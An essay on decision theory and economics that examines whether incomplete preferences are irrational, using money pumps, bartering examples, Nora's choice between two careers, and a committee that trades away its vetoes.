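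Gustafsson finds a fault in Broome's wording that matters for agents with preference gaps. Two outcomes might be so unlike each other that rationality requires a gap between them. Preferring either would then be irrational, so Broome's principle would treat them as the same outcome. Gustafsson proposes to merge two outcomes only when rationality requires indifference between them. This seems the better rule here, because a market that can't prefer one distribution of wealth to another isn't indifferent between them either, so the two distributions stay separate.

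Neither principle is enough to determine which differences are worth caring about. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home" into two options, we would have to know whether the feeling changes the value of staying at home. Filipović argues that we can't settle that without first deciding whether Maurice may treat the two versions as different. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting options and accept that a rule such as transitivity applies in some domains and not others.

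Mamou (2018) defends a more permissive view in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything the agent cares about, and on his account it sets no standard for whether the agent should care. A trader who enjoys going round the cycle would then be making an ordinary purchase at $3 a lap.

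Even on this view, we can check whether she enjoys it by offering her a whole lap as a package, in which she pays $3 to go from X through Y and Z and back to X. She will buy the package if she likes laps enough, but if she cares only about what she ends up with and how much money she has, she will refuse it, although she would accept each of its three trades separately.

John and David's order effect doesn't depend on any of this. An anchovy pizza is the same to them whether they got it before or after refusing mushroom, so they never need to split any of their five toppings into separate options based on earlier trades.

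## Two people bartering from the same start

John and David share one pizza, but people usually own their goods separately. A trade that both people accept can then also change which of them is richer. Suppose Alice has 8 peppers and 2 mushrooms, and Bob has 2 peppers and 8 mushrooms. They can divide the vegetables as finely as they like, and each values a bundle at its number of peppers times its number of mushrooms, so both start with a bundle worth 16.

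If Alice gives Bob 3.5 peppers for 2.5 mushrooms, she ends with 4.5 of each, worth 20.25 to her, and he ends with 5.5 of each, worth 30.25 to him. If she gives 2.5 peppers for 3.5 mushrooms, she ends with 5.5 of each and he ends with 4.5. Both prefer either result to what they had, but Bob prefers the first and Alice the second, so the pair has a preference gap between the two results. If someone proposes both trades in turn, Alice and Bob accept whichever comes first and refuse the other.

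After either trade, they will refuse all further trades too. Each person now has equal numbers of peppers and mushrooms, which gives the highest product possible for a fixed total number of vegetables. Any further trade would leave at least one of them with a different mix and no more vegetables in total, so that person's product would fall.

Trade can stop only when each person holds as many peppers as mushrooms. There are ten of each vegetable, so if Alice has more peppers than mushrooms, Bob has more mushrooms than peppers, and a small one-for-one swap raises both products. Alice won't accept fewer than 4 of each, because her starting product was 16, which is 4 × 4. Bob won't either, so Alice can't get more than 6 of each. Trade can end at any split within these limits, since Alice can reach *s* of each by giving Bob 8 − *s* peppers for *s* − 2 mushrooms. At exactly 4 she only breaks even,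 but the veto rule permits this because Bob gains.

Each trade rules out some of these ends. Suppose Alice first gives 2 peppers for 1 mushroom. She now has a bundle worth 18 and Bob has one worth 28, so she can finish with between about 4.24 and 4.71 of each. If she had first given 1 pepper for 2 mushrooms, her range would have been about 5.29 to 5.76. Both people gain from either opening trade, but which one they make determines who ends up richer.

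You can't tell from the final price which of them that is. Wherever they stop, each would swap a tiny amount of one vegetable only for at least as much of the other, so the price is one for one. At that price, Alice and Bob both started with vegetables worth 10 mushrooms. After the first of the two trades above, her vegetables are worth 9 and his are worth 11.

### How wealth acts as hidden state

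As long as Alice and Bob have the same tastes, this division of wealth doesn't affect how they deal with outsiders. Suppose they have 10 peppers and 10 mushrooms between them, and a dealer offers to exchange some of these. Alice and Bob can share the result as they please. If Alice owned 45% of everything before the trade, she can take 45% of the new total and leave Bob 55%. Both gain if their total peppers times their total mushrooms is above 100. If it is below 100, at least one of them loses however they share. The test is the same if Alice owns 55%. To the dealer, they look like one person who values a bundle by multiplying its peppers by its mushrooms, so this market does have a representative agent.

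Now suppose their tastes differ. Alice's utility is the logarithm of her peppers plus half the logarithm of her mushrooms, and Bob's has the two weights swapped. We can compare bundles using peppers² × mushrooms for Alice and peppers × mushrooms² for Bob, because these products rank bundles in the same order as the utilities. When one pepper trades for one mushroom, Alice wants twice as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob wants twice as many mushrooms as peppers.

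A dealer offers this market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Suppose Alice owns 40,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Bob owns one pepper and two mushrooms. The decision is effectively hers, and she accepts because the trade raises her product by about 32%. Now suppose Bob owns 10,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Alice owns two peppers and one mushroom. He refuses because the trade would lower his product by 12.5%. The price inside the market was one for one in both cases, so the dealer couldn't have used it to predict the answer.

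The two markets in this example start with different owners, so they show hidden state but not path dependence. To show path dependence, both cases must begin with the same holdings. Let Alice start with 4 peppers and 16 mushrooms, and Bob with 16 peppers and 4 mushrooms, so that each has a product of 256. Here are two trades that both would accept:

| | Alice gives 12 mushrooms for 6 peppers | Alice gives 6 mushrooms for 12 peppers |
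|---|---|---|
| Alice's final bundle | 10 peppers, 4 mushrooms | 16 peppers, 10 mushrooms |
| Bob's final bundle | 10 peppers, 16 mushrooms | 4 peppers, 10 mushrooms |
| Alice's product | 400 | 2,560 |
| Bob's product | 2,560 | 400 |
| Price of a mushroom | 1.25 peppers | 0.8 peppers |

In each column, Alice and Bob value a mushroom at the same number of peppers, so they have no more trades to make with each other. If a dealer now offers one pepper for one mushroom, they refuse after the first trade and accept after the second.

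Here the wealth isn't completely hidden, since the price of a mushroom depends on who is rich. But suppose Alice and Bob then join a much larger market where vegetables trade one for one. If they made the first trade, Alice's vegetables are worth 14 and Bob's are worth 26, and they buy and sell until together they hold 18 peppers and 22 mushrooms. If they made the second trade instead, their wealth is reversed, and they end up with 22 peppers and 18 mushrooms. They start with the same goods and face the same final price in both cases, but their combined portfolio differs, as it does for the financial markets in *Why Subagents?*.

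### Waiting for the right price

The economist Francis Edgeworth studied this kind of barter in 1881. According to HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, his contribution lay dormant until Martin Shubik revived it in 1959. Uzawa (1989), in *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process*, credits Edgeworth with showing graphically that where two people end up after bartering depends on the path they take as well as on their initial holdings. Economists call a market process *determinate* if the initial holdings alone fix where it ends, so barter is not determinate.

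Léon Walras described a market process that is path-independent. In his *tâtonnement* ("groping"), an auctioneer announces prices and people report what they would buy and sell. The auctioneer raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus, and nobody trades until every market balances. In the first example, Alice and Bob would each spend half their wealth on peppers and half on mushrooms. Only a one-for-one price balances their orders, and at that price each gets 5 of both. The order in which the auctioneer tries prices doesn't affect this result, because nobody's holdings change until the end.

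But the auctioneer may never find the right prices. Negishi (1962), in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*, describes an example by Herbert Scarf with three people and three goods, which we can call bread, butter and jam. The first person owns a unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and butter. The second owns a unit of butter and wants equal amounts of butter and jam, and the third owns a unit of jam and wants equal amounts of jam and bread. Markets balance only when all three prices are equal. From almost any other starting prices, the auctioneer keeps moving the prices around this point without ever reaching it.

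Barter under the veto rule can solve the problem in two trades. The first person swaps half her bread for half the second person's butter. The second person is no worse off, because butter is useless to him without jam. He then swaps the bread he received for half the third person's jam. Each person now has half a unit of each of the two goods they want.

The rule also permits a much less equal outcome. The second person could give all his butter to the first at the start, since butter alone does him no good. She would then have a full unit of each of the two goods she wants, while the other two people could make nothing they want. They could gain only by taking something she uses, so she would veto any further trade.

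### Does barter reach an efficient end?

A division is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if nobody can gain without someone else losing. John and David had to stop trading because there were only finitely many pizzas, but with divisible goods the total utility can keep rising by ever smaller amounts. Suppose Alice starts with 8 peppers and 2 mushrooms again, with the same tastes as Bob, and they swap one pepper for one mushroom, then half for half, then a quarter for a quarter, and so on. Both gain every time, but Alice only approaches 6 peppers and 4 mushrooms. Both would have done better by swapping three for three at the start. A proof that barter reaches an efficient division therefore needs some assumption about which trades people find, as well as which they accept.

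Negishi reviews several attempts to supply one. In the first, which Uzawa named the *Edgeworth process*, people trade if and only if some exchange at current prices would benefit at least one of them and hurt nobody. This is the veto rule with the added condition that each person gives and gets goods of equal value at current prices. Meanwhile, prices rise for goods in short supply and fall for goods in surplus.

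In Uzawa's version, people move towards the division with the highest weighted sum of utilities, among those that current prices allow and that leave nobody worse off. Each person's weight can represent his bargaining power. Uzawa proved that under some further assumptions this process always converges to an equilibrium. With two people and two goods, it ends on the *contract curve*, the set of all efficient divisions. For Alice and Bob with identical tastes, this curve is the set of equal-quantity splits.

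Prices can block this process. Suppose the price in the first example is five mushrooms for a pepper. Alice and Bob both want to sell peppers at that price, so they can't trade. Mushrooms are then in short supply, so their price rises until a trade becomes possible. Negishi explains that Frank Hahn's proof for the Edgeworth process assumes that whenever trade is stuck, the good everyone most wants at current prices is in short supply. This assumption may fail if some goods are close substitutes.

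None of this determines which efficient division they will reach. If their first trades are one for one, Alice and Bob end with 5 of each vegetable. If Alice instead gives two peppers for each of her first mushrooms, she ends with fewer than 5 of each, even though the rate later falls to one for one.

Hahn and Negishi (1962), in *A Theorem on Non-Tatonnement Stability*, use a different rule, under which only buyers can go short when demand for a good exceeds supply, and only sellers can have goods left over when supply exceeds demand. Anyone still trying to buy therefore faces a rising price, and anyone still trying to sell faces a falling one. The bundle each person can hope to buy gets worse until the market balances, so the sum of the utilities people hope for falls over time. In the Edgeworth process, the utility of what people actually hold rises.

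Hahn and Negishi proved that their process approaches an equilibrium, but their rule doesn't specify who goes without when there is a shortage. Negishi describes the rule as "first come, first served", so there can be an order effect. He also gives an example in which people share each shortage in fixed proportions. The choice between these arrangements affects who trades at the early prices and therefore who ends up richer.

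Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975), in *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process*, model people who propose trades at random instead of using market prices. A new agreement replaces the last one only if nobody considers it worse. Hurwicz and his coauthors prove that the chance of getting close to an efficient division in the next round never falls below some fixed positive number, which rules out an endless series of ever smaller gains. So, with probability one, people's utilities approach those of an efficient division. The theorem doesn't determine which one, and different random proposals can lead to different outcomes.

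The result holds under much weaker conditions than the usual theory of competitive markets requires, including when people dislike mixed bundles or when larger producers are more efficient. In one example, two people share a single good, and each prefers certain amounts to anything in between. Each of the four efficient divisions gives both people the highest utility they can get. The random proposals still determine how much of the good each person gets, but neither person cares which of the four divisions they reach.

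Random proposals can also fail. Hurwicz and colleagues give a case with two goods, one of which nobody owns. The first trader owns a unit of the other good, and the only efficient division gives half of it to the second trader. The first trader picks his bids at random from a plane, but because of the shape of his set of possible trades, the bids needed to reach this division all lie on a line. His chance of picking one is zero, so the two never make the trade, although neither would object to it.

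### More than two traders

With more people, Edgeworth's answer depends on whether they can cancel earlier agreements. Suppose there are two people like Alice and two like Bob, and each values a bundle at the number of peppers times the number of mushrooms. Each Alice has agreed to end with 4.5 of each vegetable, and each Bob with 5.5. The two Alices could cancel and deal with only one of the Bobs. Together the three started with 18 peppers and 12 mushrooms. If that Bob got 7 peppers and 4.5 mushrooms, and each Alice got 5.5 peppers and 3.75 mushrooms, all three would do better than under the original agreement.

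A division is in the *core* if no group of traders could all do better using only what they started with. With one Alice and one Bob, the core contains every equal-quantity split from 4 to 6. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that adding more copies of each trader shrinks the core towards the divisions that competitive markets would produce. In this example, that division gives everyone 5 of each good.

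This doesn't help if trades are final. Once the four people have exchanged vegetables, the second Bob has 5.5 of each and can veto any trade that makes him worse off. The Alices can no longer get back the 8 peppers they each started with. More traders give each person more possible partners, but don't let anyone undo a trade already made on poor terms.

Axtell (2005) compares Walras's auctioneer with a market in which small groups form, trade among themselves and break up. He argues that the auctioneer's calculations would be too hard for the auctioneer to be a plausible account of real markets. When people trade in pairs, the number of exchanges needed grows only in proportion to the number of people and the square of the number of goods. Axtell finds that trading in small groups is always stable but path-dependent. Different people pay different prices, wealth changes hands, and the final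 division isn't in the core.

Such trading usually leads to a good division of the goods, though not a predictable one. *Stable processes of exchange* (Maroulis and Reiter, 2008) simulated traders with several kinds of preferences and found that they reached efficient divisions with high probability. Ghosal and Porter study people who meet in random pairs and accept only trades that improve on what they currently hold. These traders approach, with probability one, a division that no pair can improve by trading. Such a division may not be efficient, because three people may still be able to gain from a trade that no two of them would make.

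People who start in the same position can also finish in different ones. Foley points out that the standard theory of competitive markets rules this out by assuming that all trade happens at the final prices. Everyone's goods are then worth as much after trading as before, and people with the same tastes and initial goods end up equally well off. Neither is guaranteed when people trade before they know the final prices. Suppose one Alice gives her Bob 3.5 peppers for 2.5 mushrooms, while the other gives her Bob 2.5 peppers for 3.5 mushrooms. The first Alice ends with 4.5 of each vegetable and the second with 5.5. If all four then meet, they won't trade, because each already has equal numbers of peppers and mushrooms.

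## Choosing between two careers

Nora earns $60,000 a year as a lawyer and could earn the same teaching music. She has thought hard about both jobs and prefers neither. A pay difference of $10,000 a year would be enough to decide her choice, but $1,000 would not. A is the law job at its current pay, A+ is the law job at $61,000, A- is the law job at $59,000, and B is the teaching job at $60,000. She prefers A+ to A and A to A-, but has no preference between B and any of the three.

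The example adapts John Broome's choice between two careers that can't be ranked. John and David's gap came from a disagreement, but Nora is one person, so we might expect her to make up her mind. If she follows the veto rule instead, she will stay a lawyer because she already is one. Had she started as a teacher, she would have stayed a teacher. Is it irrational for such an important choice to depend on where she started?

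### Two pairs of offers

Suppose Nora gets two specific offers, one after the other. The first is always to swap A for B. In the *souring tree*, the second is to swap B for A-. In the *sweetening tree*, it is to swap B for A+. Her answers determine where she ends up:

| Nora's answers | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses B | A | A |
| Accepts B, refuses the second offer | B | B |
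| Accepts both offers | A- | A+ |

Someone who picks freely whenever she has no preference could end up in any row. If Nora tosses a coin at each offer, she keeps A half the time, stops at B a quarter of the time, and accepts both offers a quarter of the time. In the souring tree, that gives her a one-in-four chance of doing her old job for less money.

Under the veto rule she refuses B and keeps A in both trees. This protects her in the souring tree, but in the sweetening tree she misses out on A+. She can't answer the first offer differently in the two trees, because the offer is the same in both and the rule doesn't take into account what comes later.

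### Compelled and permitted trades

Nora's preferences *compel* a trade if she prefers what she would get to what she has. They *permit* a trade if she doesn't prefer what she has. Her preferences permit every trade in the two trees but compel none of them. The circular trader's preferences compelled every trade that cost her money.

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, distinguishes the choices that preferences allow, the choices they require, and the choices a person actually makes. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, we can infer that her preferences allowed the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple. Preferences can therefore explain why she didn't choose certain things, but often not why she chose one particular thing. Nora's preferences explain why she wouldn't swap A directly for A-, but not why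 she is a lawyer rather than a teacher. Something else must explain that, such as a coin toss or the job she happened to get first.

Gustafsson makes a similar distinction among money pumps. A pump is *forcing* if rationality requires the victim to accept every step. The souring tree isn't forcing, so it is a poor way to exploit Nora. She may stop at B, having made only an even swap with the dealer. Unlike the circular trader, she can also refuse the first trade without acting against any of her preferences.

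One might make three complaints about Nora. She may end up with something worse than she could have had, she may be ranking the jobs inconsistently, or she may be basing her career on an irrelevant fact.

### Ending up with something worse

The complaint about loss is strongest if Nora picks freely. In the souring tree she can finish with A-, when she could have kept A by doing nothing. The loss can grow if the offers continue with teaching at $59,000, law at $58,000, teaching at $58,000, and so on. Each job pays at most $1,000 less than the one before, so she never prefers her current job to the next one. After 40 swaps she is a lawyer earning $40,000.

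Suppose Nora knows both offers in the souring tree are coming. Gustafsson argues that her first trade is the mistake. He assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, and he thinks she does nothing wrong in the second trade by taking A-. By then A is gone, and she has no preference between the two jobs that remain. He adds that whether the first trade was rational can't depend on what she does later, so it was a mistake even if she stops at B. Nora should therefore refuse B, as she does under the veto rule.

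But Gustafsson then builds a pump that works on people who are cautious in this way. Nora has A and knows that up to four offers are coming. If she accepts one, the offers end:

1. Swap A for law at $59,000.
2. Swap A for law at $58,000.
3. Swap A for teaching at $60,000.
4. Swap A for teaching at $59,000.

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either job and so could end up teaching for $59,000. To avoid that, she would accept the third offer and teach for $60,000. At the second offer, she is therefore effectively choosing between law at $58,000 and teaching at $60,000. She has no preference between these, so she might take the law job. To avoid that, she accepts the first offer. She has given up $1,000 a year to protect herself from her own later choices, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

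Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. But if Nora follows the veto rule, she refuses all four offers and keeps her job at full pay. If she knows she will follow the rule, she also has nothing to protect herself from.

He anticipates a reply like this, in which the agent is certain how she will settle choices between options she can't rank. He answers that his argument doesn't rely on any assumption about what she expects to do. It would fail only if breaking her own rule at the fourth offer were irrational, and he rules that out with a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. According to this principle, whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the tree she can no longer reach. So his argument gives Nora no reason to expect a loss if she reliably keeps what she has. It does show that she would be in trouble if she regarded every undominated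 option as open at every step.

The veto rule does worse in the sweetening tree, where it keeps Nora from getting A+, just as it kept John and David from getting pepperoni. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdraws his 2019 claim that nothing is inherently wrong with an agent that refuses to trade in either direction. His reason is that such an agent could do better by committing in advance to fill the gaps in its preferences.

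Filling the gap isn't enough if Nora still judges each trade on its own. If she ranks B above both A+ and A, she swaps to B and stays there. If she ranks B between the two, she accepts both trades and gets A+. But if she ranks B at the bottom, she refuses it and misses A+, just as she did under the veto rule. To get A+ with that ranking, she also has to look ahead to the second trade when she is offered B.

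Looking ahead isn't enough either, if she knows she will follow the veto rule at the second offer. She would refuse to swap B for A+, so accepting the first offer would leave her with B, which she doesn't prefer to A. Someone who has a complete ranking and looks ahead avoids the loss in both trees. So do some agents that have gaps in their rankings but plan the whole series of trades.

Nora can miss A+ and still meet one standard of rationality. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study the requirement that a choice be at least as good as some reference option, such as the status quo. Nora meets this standard in both trees if she follows the veto rule. She would fail it by swapping A for B, because B isn't at least as good as A. But the standard is lenient, since she would also meet it by refusing a direct offer of A+.

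### Ranking inconsistently

Like John and David with anchovy and mushroom, Nora keeps whichever job she has, which looks inconsistent if each choice reveals a preference. The free picker looks even more inconsistent. She swaps A for B, then B for A-, and would gladly swap A- for A, so her choices form a cycle.

The economist Michael Mandler has defended such behaviour for two decades, including in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), he distinguishes two meanings of "preference". If preferences are judgments about what would make the agent better off, they can leave some options unranked relative to each other. If they are whatever the agent's choices reveal, a series of choices can form a cycle. Mandler argues that in either case the agent can avoid harm by keeping the status quo until something clearly better comes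 along.

Nora's judgments about the jobs are consistent throughout. She thinks A+ is better than A and A better than A-, whichever job she has.

Preferences that change with her job could also explain her behaviour, if she prefers law as a lawyer and teaching as a teacher. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as several agents, which makes it impossible to judge whether her decisions leave her better or worse off. This approach also makes many claims about preferences impossible to test. If Nora instead has a single set of preferences with gaps, we can predict that she will never swap A directly for A-, and we can say that she lost something if she got there indirectly. Gerasimou (2015) also explains status quo bias with one fixed set of preferences, and distinguishes it from putting off a choice, as Nora would do if she were unemployed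 and asked both employers for more time.

Suppose Nora says, when she is a lawyer, that she would need $10,000 a year more to teach, and says, when she is a teacher, that she would need $10,000 a year more to practise law. If the difference between the jobs had one price, at least one of these answers would be wrong. Mandler thinks a gap explains such pairs of answers, along with other behaviour that economists usually call biased. In *Economics without Preferences* (2025), he says people who are "of several minds" may want all their conflicting attitudes to agree before they make a change.

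*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) formalizes this idea. The agent judges options by several criteria and leaves the status quo only for something better on all of them. If several options pass that test, or if there is no status quo, the agent chooses by a single overall score. Nora could then choose one job over the other when she has neither, but refuse to leave either job once she has it.

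Richard Bradley tests choice among undominated options against the usual consistency conditions. One condition requires that an option you may choose from a large menu remain permissible when the menu shrinks. Nora's choices satisfy this condition but violate another, which requires that if two options are both permissible in a small menu, adding more options must leave both permissible or neither. She may choose A or B when only those are available, but once A+ is added she may choose B but not A. Bradley thinks this violation is appropriate, because A+ gives her a reason to reject A but no reason to reject B.

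He recommends a different test for incomplete preferences, *Suzumura consistency*. It forbids any loop of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Preferences pass this test exactly when they have a completion. Nora's preferences pass, but the circular trader's don't. So the complaint about inconsistency doesn't apply to Nora unless we count completeness itself as part of consistency.

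Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, uses a similar defence against Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who argue that "better than" isn't transitive. Handfield replies that some options in their cases may be incommensurate, and that a reasonable person would avoid bad choices among these by keeping the status quo.

### Letting the order decide

In the two trees, reversing the offers makes no difference to someone who follows the veto rule. If Nora first gets the offer that only B's holder can accept, she can't take it because she has A, and then she refuses B. Her starting job decides the outcome. The order matters if she starts as a clerk, a job she likes less than all the others, and gets open offers of A and B. Like the committee that starts with cheese, she ends up with whichever is offered first.

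The order of two job offers says nothing about which job is better. Should it be able to decide her career? The economist Charles Plott stated a condition that bears on this in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (1973). Divide a menu into two parts, S and T, choose from each part, and then choose again among the winners. A choice rule C is *path independent* if this always gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once:

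C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

The rule may select several options, so let C select every undominated option. From the menu A, B and A+, it selects B and A+. If we first compare A with B, both remain, and A is then eliminated when we compare them with A+. If we first compare A with A+, only A+ remains, and we then compare it with B and keep both. Both orders give B and A+.

This works for any finite menu if preferences are transitive. An option that is undominated on the whole menu is also undominated in its own part, so it reaches the final round, where nothing beats it. If an option is dominated on the whole menu, some undominated option is better than it. That better option reaches the final round and eliminates the dominated one, unless an earlier round already has.

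The job Nora actually holds depends on the order as well as the menu. With A and B on the menu, she holds A after one order and B after the other, though both are undominated in either order. No function of the menu alone can give both results, so the condition fails.

She could choose a single job from every menu and still satisfy path independence, but only with a complete ranking. Suppose she chose A over B, B over some third job D, and D over A. If she first compared A with B, she would keep A and then choose D over it. If she first compared B with D, she would keep B and then choose A over it. The result would depend on the order, so path independence rules out loops of three. It also rules out longer loops, because she has an answer for every pair and so any longer loop would contain a loop of three. Her pairwise choices therefore form a complete ranking, and she always chooses the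 highest-ranked job on the menu.

If we require that the order never affect which job Nora ends up with, even under open offers, we are requiring her to fill her preference gaps. So we can't use the order effect as independent evidence that having gaps is irrational. Her preferences determine only the set of undominated jobs, and that set is already path independent.

Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) give practical reasons to want path independence when a firm chooses among contracts. Without it, the contracts the firm selects can depend on the order in which it reviews them. The firm may regret rejecting some offers, and whoever sets the order may favour certain applicants. Under open offers, Nora has no such regret, because she never ends up with a job worse than one she refused. But whoever arranges the interviews can still choose her career.

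A coin toss would be just as irrelevant to the merits of the two jobs. If she tossed a new coin at every offer, she could still end up with A- in the souring tree. She could instead toss one coin before any offers arrived and use it to decide whether to rank B above or below all the law jobs. That would remove the order effect under open offers, but only by giving her a complete ranking picked at random.

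### Whether the past should matter

The veto rule relies on Nora already having a job she can keep. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* explains a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden in which you have no such default. On Monday you put $50 in one of two boxes, one with tickets for a safari and the other with tickets for a scuba diving trip. On Tuesday you take one box. You have no preference between the trips, and adding $50 to either wouldn't make you prefer it. If you put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box, you lose $50 for nothing, because you could have put the money in the scuba box.

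Three plausible claims conflict here:

- Rational preferences can have gaps.
- You may choose any undominated option.
- You may not take the box without the money.

On Tuesday both boxes are undominated, so the first two claims together imply that you may take either. Bradley reads Adam Elga and Martin Peterson as rejecting the claim that rational preferences can have gaps. Gustafsson's conclusion implies that he rejects it too.

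Hedden seems to accept that you may take the box without the money. He defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what is rational for you to do depends only on your present state of mind. Your choice on Monday is over, so it can't make it irrational to take either box on Tuesday. For the same reason, if Nora has swapped A for B, she may take A-, even though she once had A. On this view, Nora may follow the veto rule, since she may keep A whenever she doesn't prefer to leave it. But the view doesn't require her to follow the rule, and it doesn't make ending up with A- a failure of rationality.

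Seamus Bradley rejects the claim that you may choose any undominated option. He builds on Ruth Chang, who argues that whether you may choose either of two items on a par depends on your other choices. On her view, past choices change what rationality requires. If Nora has given up A for B, she should refuse A-, but someone who has B and never had A could rationally take A-.

Chang also thinks you can create a new reason by an act of will when your other reasons fail to settle a choice. Nora could commit herself to law, much as people commit themselves to a marriage, and then she would have a reason to stay. If she drifted into law without committing to it, she would have no such reason. Bradley thinks the earlier choice alone commits you to fitting your later choices to it, just as asserting a claim commits you to its implications, whether or not you have thought about them.

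Why should Nora honour a commitment she could drop without losing anything? In *Are intentions reasons?* (2001), Broome denies that people can give themselves reasons just by forming intentions. If they could, deciding to do something unjustified could make it the right thing to do. He thinks intentions instead require people to be consistent. If Nora intends to stay in law, she can meet this requirement by making her other intentions fit or by giving up that one, so it doesn't show that she should stay.

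Bradley's answer is more modest than Chang's. Honouring this particular commitment may make little difference, just as exercising this Tuesday makes little difference, but the general policy is beneficial. And since the agent's preferences don't settle the choice, none of them counts against following the policy. This seems a good reply for the souring tree, where honouring her first swap lets Nora choose among options that her preferences leave open and never requires her to take something she likes less.

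The veto rule requires less than this, because it depends only on Nora's current job and she doesn't have to remember anything. But two people choosing between the same two jobs will choose differently under the rule if one is currently a lawyer and the other a teacher. A defender of the rule has to explain why their current jobs should matter. Mandler's reason is that a person who leaves the status quo only for something clearly better can't end up worse off.

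Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, considers a different reason, namely that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. Nora might care about the practice she has built in a way she couldn't care about one she had yet to build.

We can separate the two defences by supposing that Nora gets only one offer in her life, to swap A for B. No later trade could turn that swap into a loss, so Mandler's safety argument gives her no reason to refuse. If she still ought to favour her current job, the reason must be like Nebel's. She would then have some preference for keeping that job, and the two careers would no longer be an example of a pure preference gap.

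## A committee that contracts in advance

Alice and Bob get two proposals from outside their market. Under the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so they keep what they had. Accepting both would have left Bob with as many mushrooms as before and Alice with 2 more peppers. She could then have given him one, leaving each of them a pepper better off.

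Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, used this example against Wentworth's 2019 view of markets. He agreed that nobody can pump money out of a market just because its preferences have gaps, but objected that such a market passes up sure gains. Soares argues that a trader who refuses to give a mushroom for a pepper should be willing to give a pepper for two mushrooms. Making both trades would leave the trader with an extra mushroom, so refusing both means missing a sure gain. Soares expects people who want more goods to notice this and find a way around their own vetoes.

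Sometimes Alice and Bob only need to share the proceeds. The market in *Why Subagents?* accepts a trade if some division of the proceeds leaves no trader worse off. If Alice would swap her pepper for one of Bob's 2 new mushrooms, that market accepts the first proposal even without the second. The vetoes leave Alice and Bob worse off only when they can't compensate each other trade by trade.

In another example from Soares, Alice and Bob can't pay each other at all. They know they will get one of two proposals, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. Under the veto rule, whoever would lose the dollar blocks the proposal. If they agree beforehand to accept either one, each gains $499,999.50 on average. Whoever turns out to lose the dollar will want to veto the proposal, so Alice and Bob must agree before they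 know which one is coming, and the agreement must still bind them afterwards.

### Exchanging vetoes

*Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth credits Soares with changing his mind, develops this objection into a general argument against preference gaps. Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

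Suppose they start each evening with cheese and get two open offers. On half of the evenings the offers are mushroom and then anchovy, and on the other half they are anchovy and then pepperoni. The table compares the veto rule with the contract and with two simpler agreements, in which one man's ranking always decides:

| Agreement | Mushroom, then anchovy | Anchovy, then pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
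|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | Mushroom | Anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| They exchange vetoes | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| David's ranking decides | Anchovy | Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| John's ranking decides | Mushroom | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Exchanging vetoes is the only one of these agreements that helps both men. They still eat anchovy half the time, but the rest of the time they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni.

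When the offers are mushroom and then anchovy, the contract leaves John one point worse off and David two points better off. On the other evenings, it leaves David one point worse off and John two points better off. They learn from the first offer which kind of evening it is, so if it is mushroom, John will immediately want his veto back. If they share a pizza every week, he may keep his promise so that David keeps his. On a single evening, something else has to make John keep his promise.

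The exchange works well here because the two promises apply equally often. Suppose instead that anchovy and then pepperoni arrive on three evenings in four, and mushroom and then anchovy on only one. Under the veto rule, John averages 1.25 and David 2.5. Exchanging vetoes would double John's average to 2.5, but David would refuse because his own would fall to 2.25. He would be giving way three times as often as John.

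*Why Not Subagents?* solves this by adding chance to the contract. As soon as John and David sign, they draw random numbers to decide which promises will apply. In this example, John always gives up his veto, and David gives his up with a probability of one third. They now eat anchovy on all evenings when mushroom comes first and on two thirds of the others, which makes three evenings in four, as often as before. They eat pepperoni one evening in four, as often as they used to eat mushroom. John's average rises to 1.5 and David's to 2.75.

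The contract keeps the chance of anchovy fixed and only moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. It therefore helps any two people who share John and David's rankings, however strong their preferences are, so nobody has to measure how much either man likes anchovy.

### Which gaps cause the trouble

*Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers option B to option A but has no preference between either of them and a third option C. For the pizza committee, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The general method is to add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another, choosing the two probabilities so that C comes up as often as before.

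Such a choice is always possible, because raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common. If adding both preferences with certainty would make C more common than it was originally, the committee can keep the second preference certain and lower the probability of the first until C returns to its original frequency. If it would make C rarer, the committee can keep the first certain and lower the probability of the second, as in the example with David's one-third chance.

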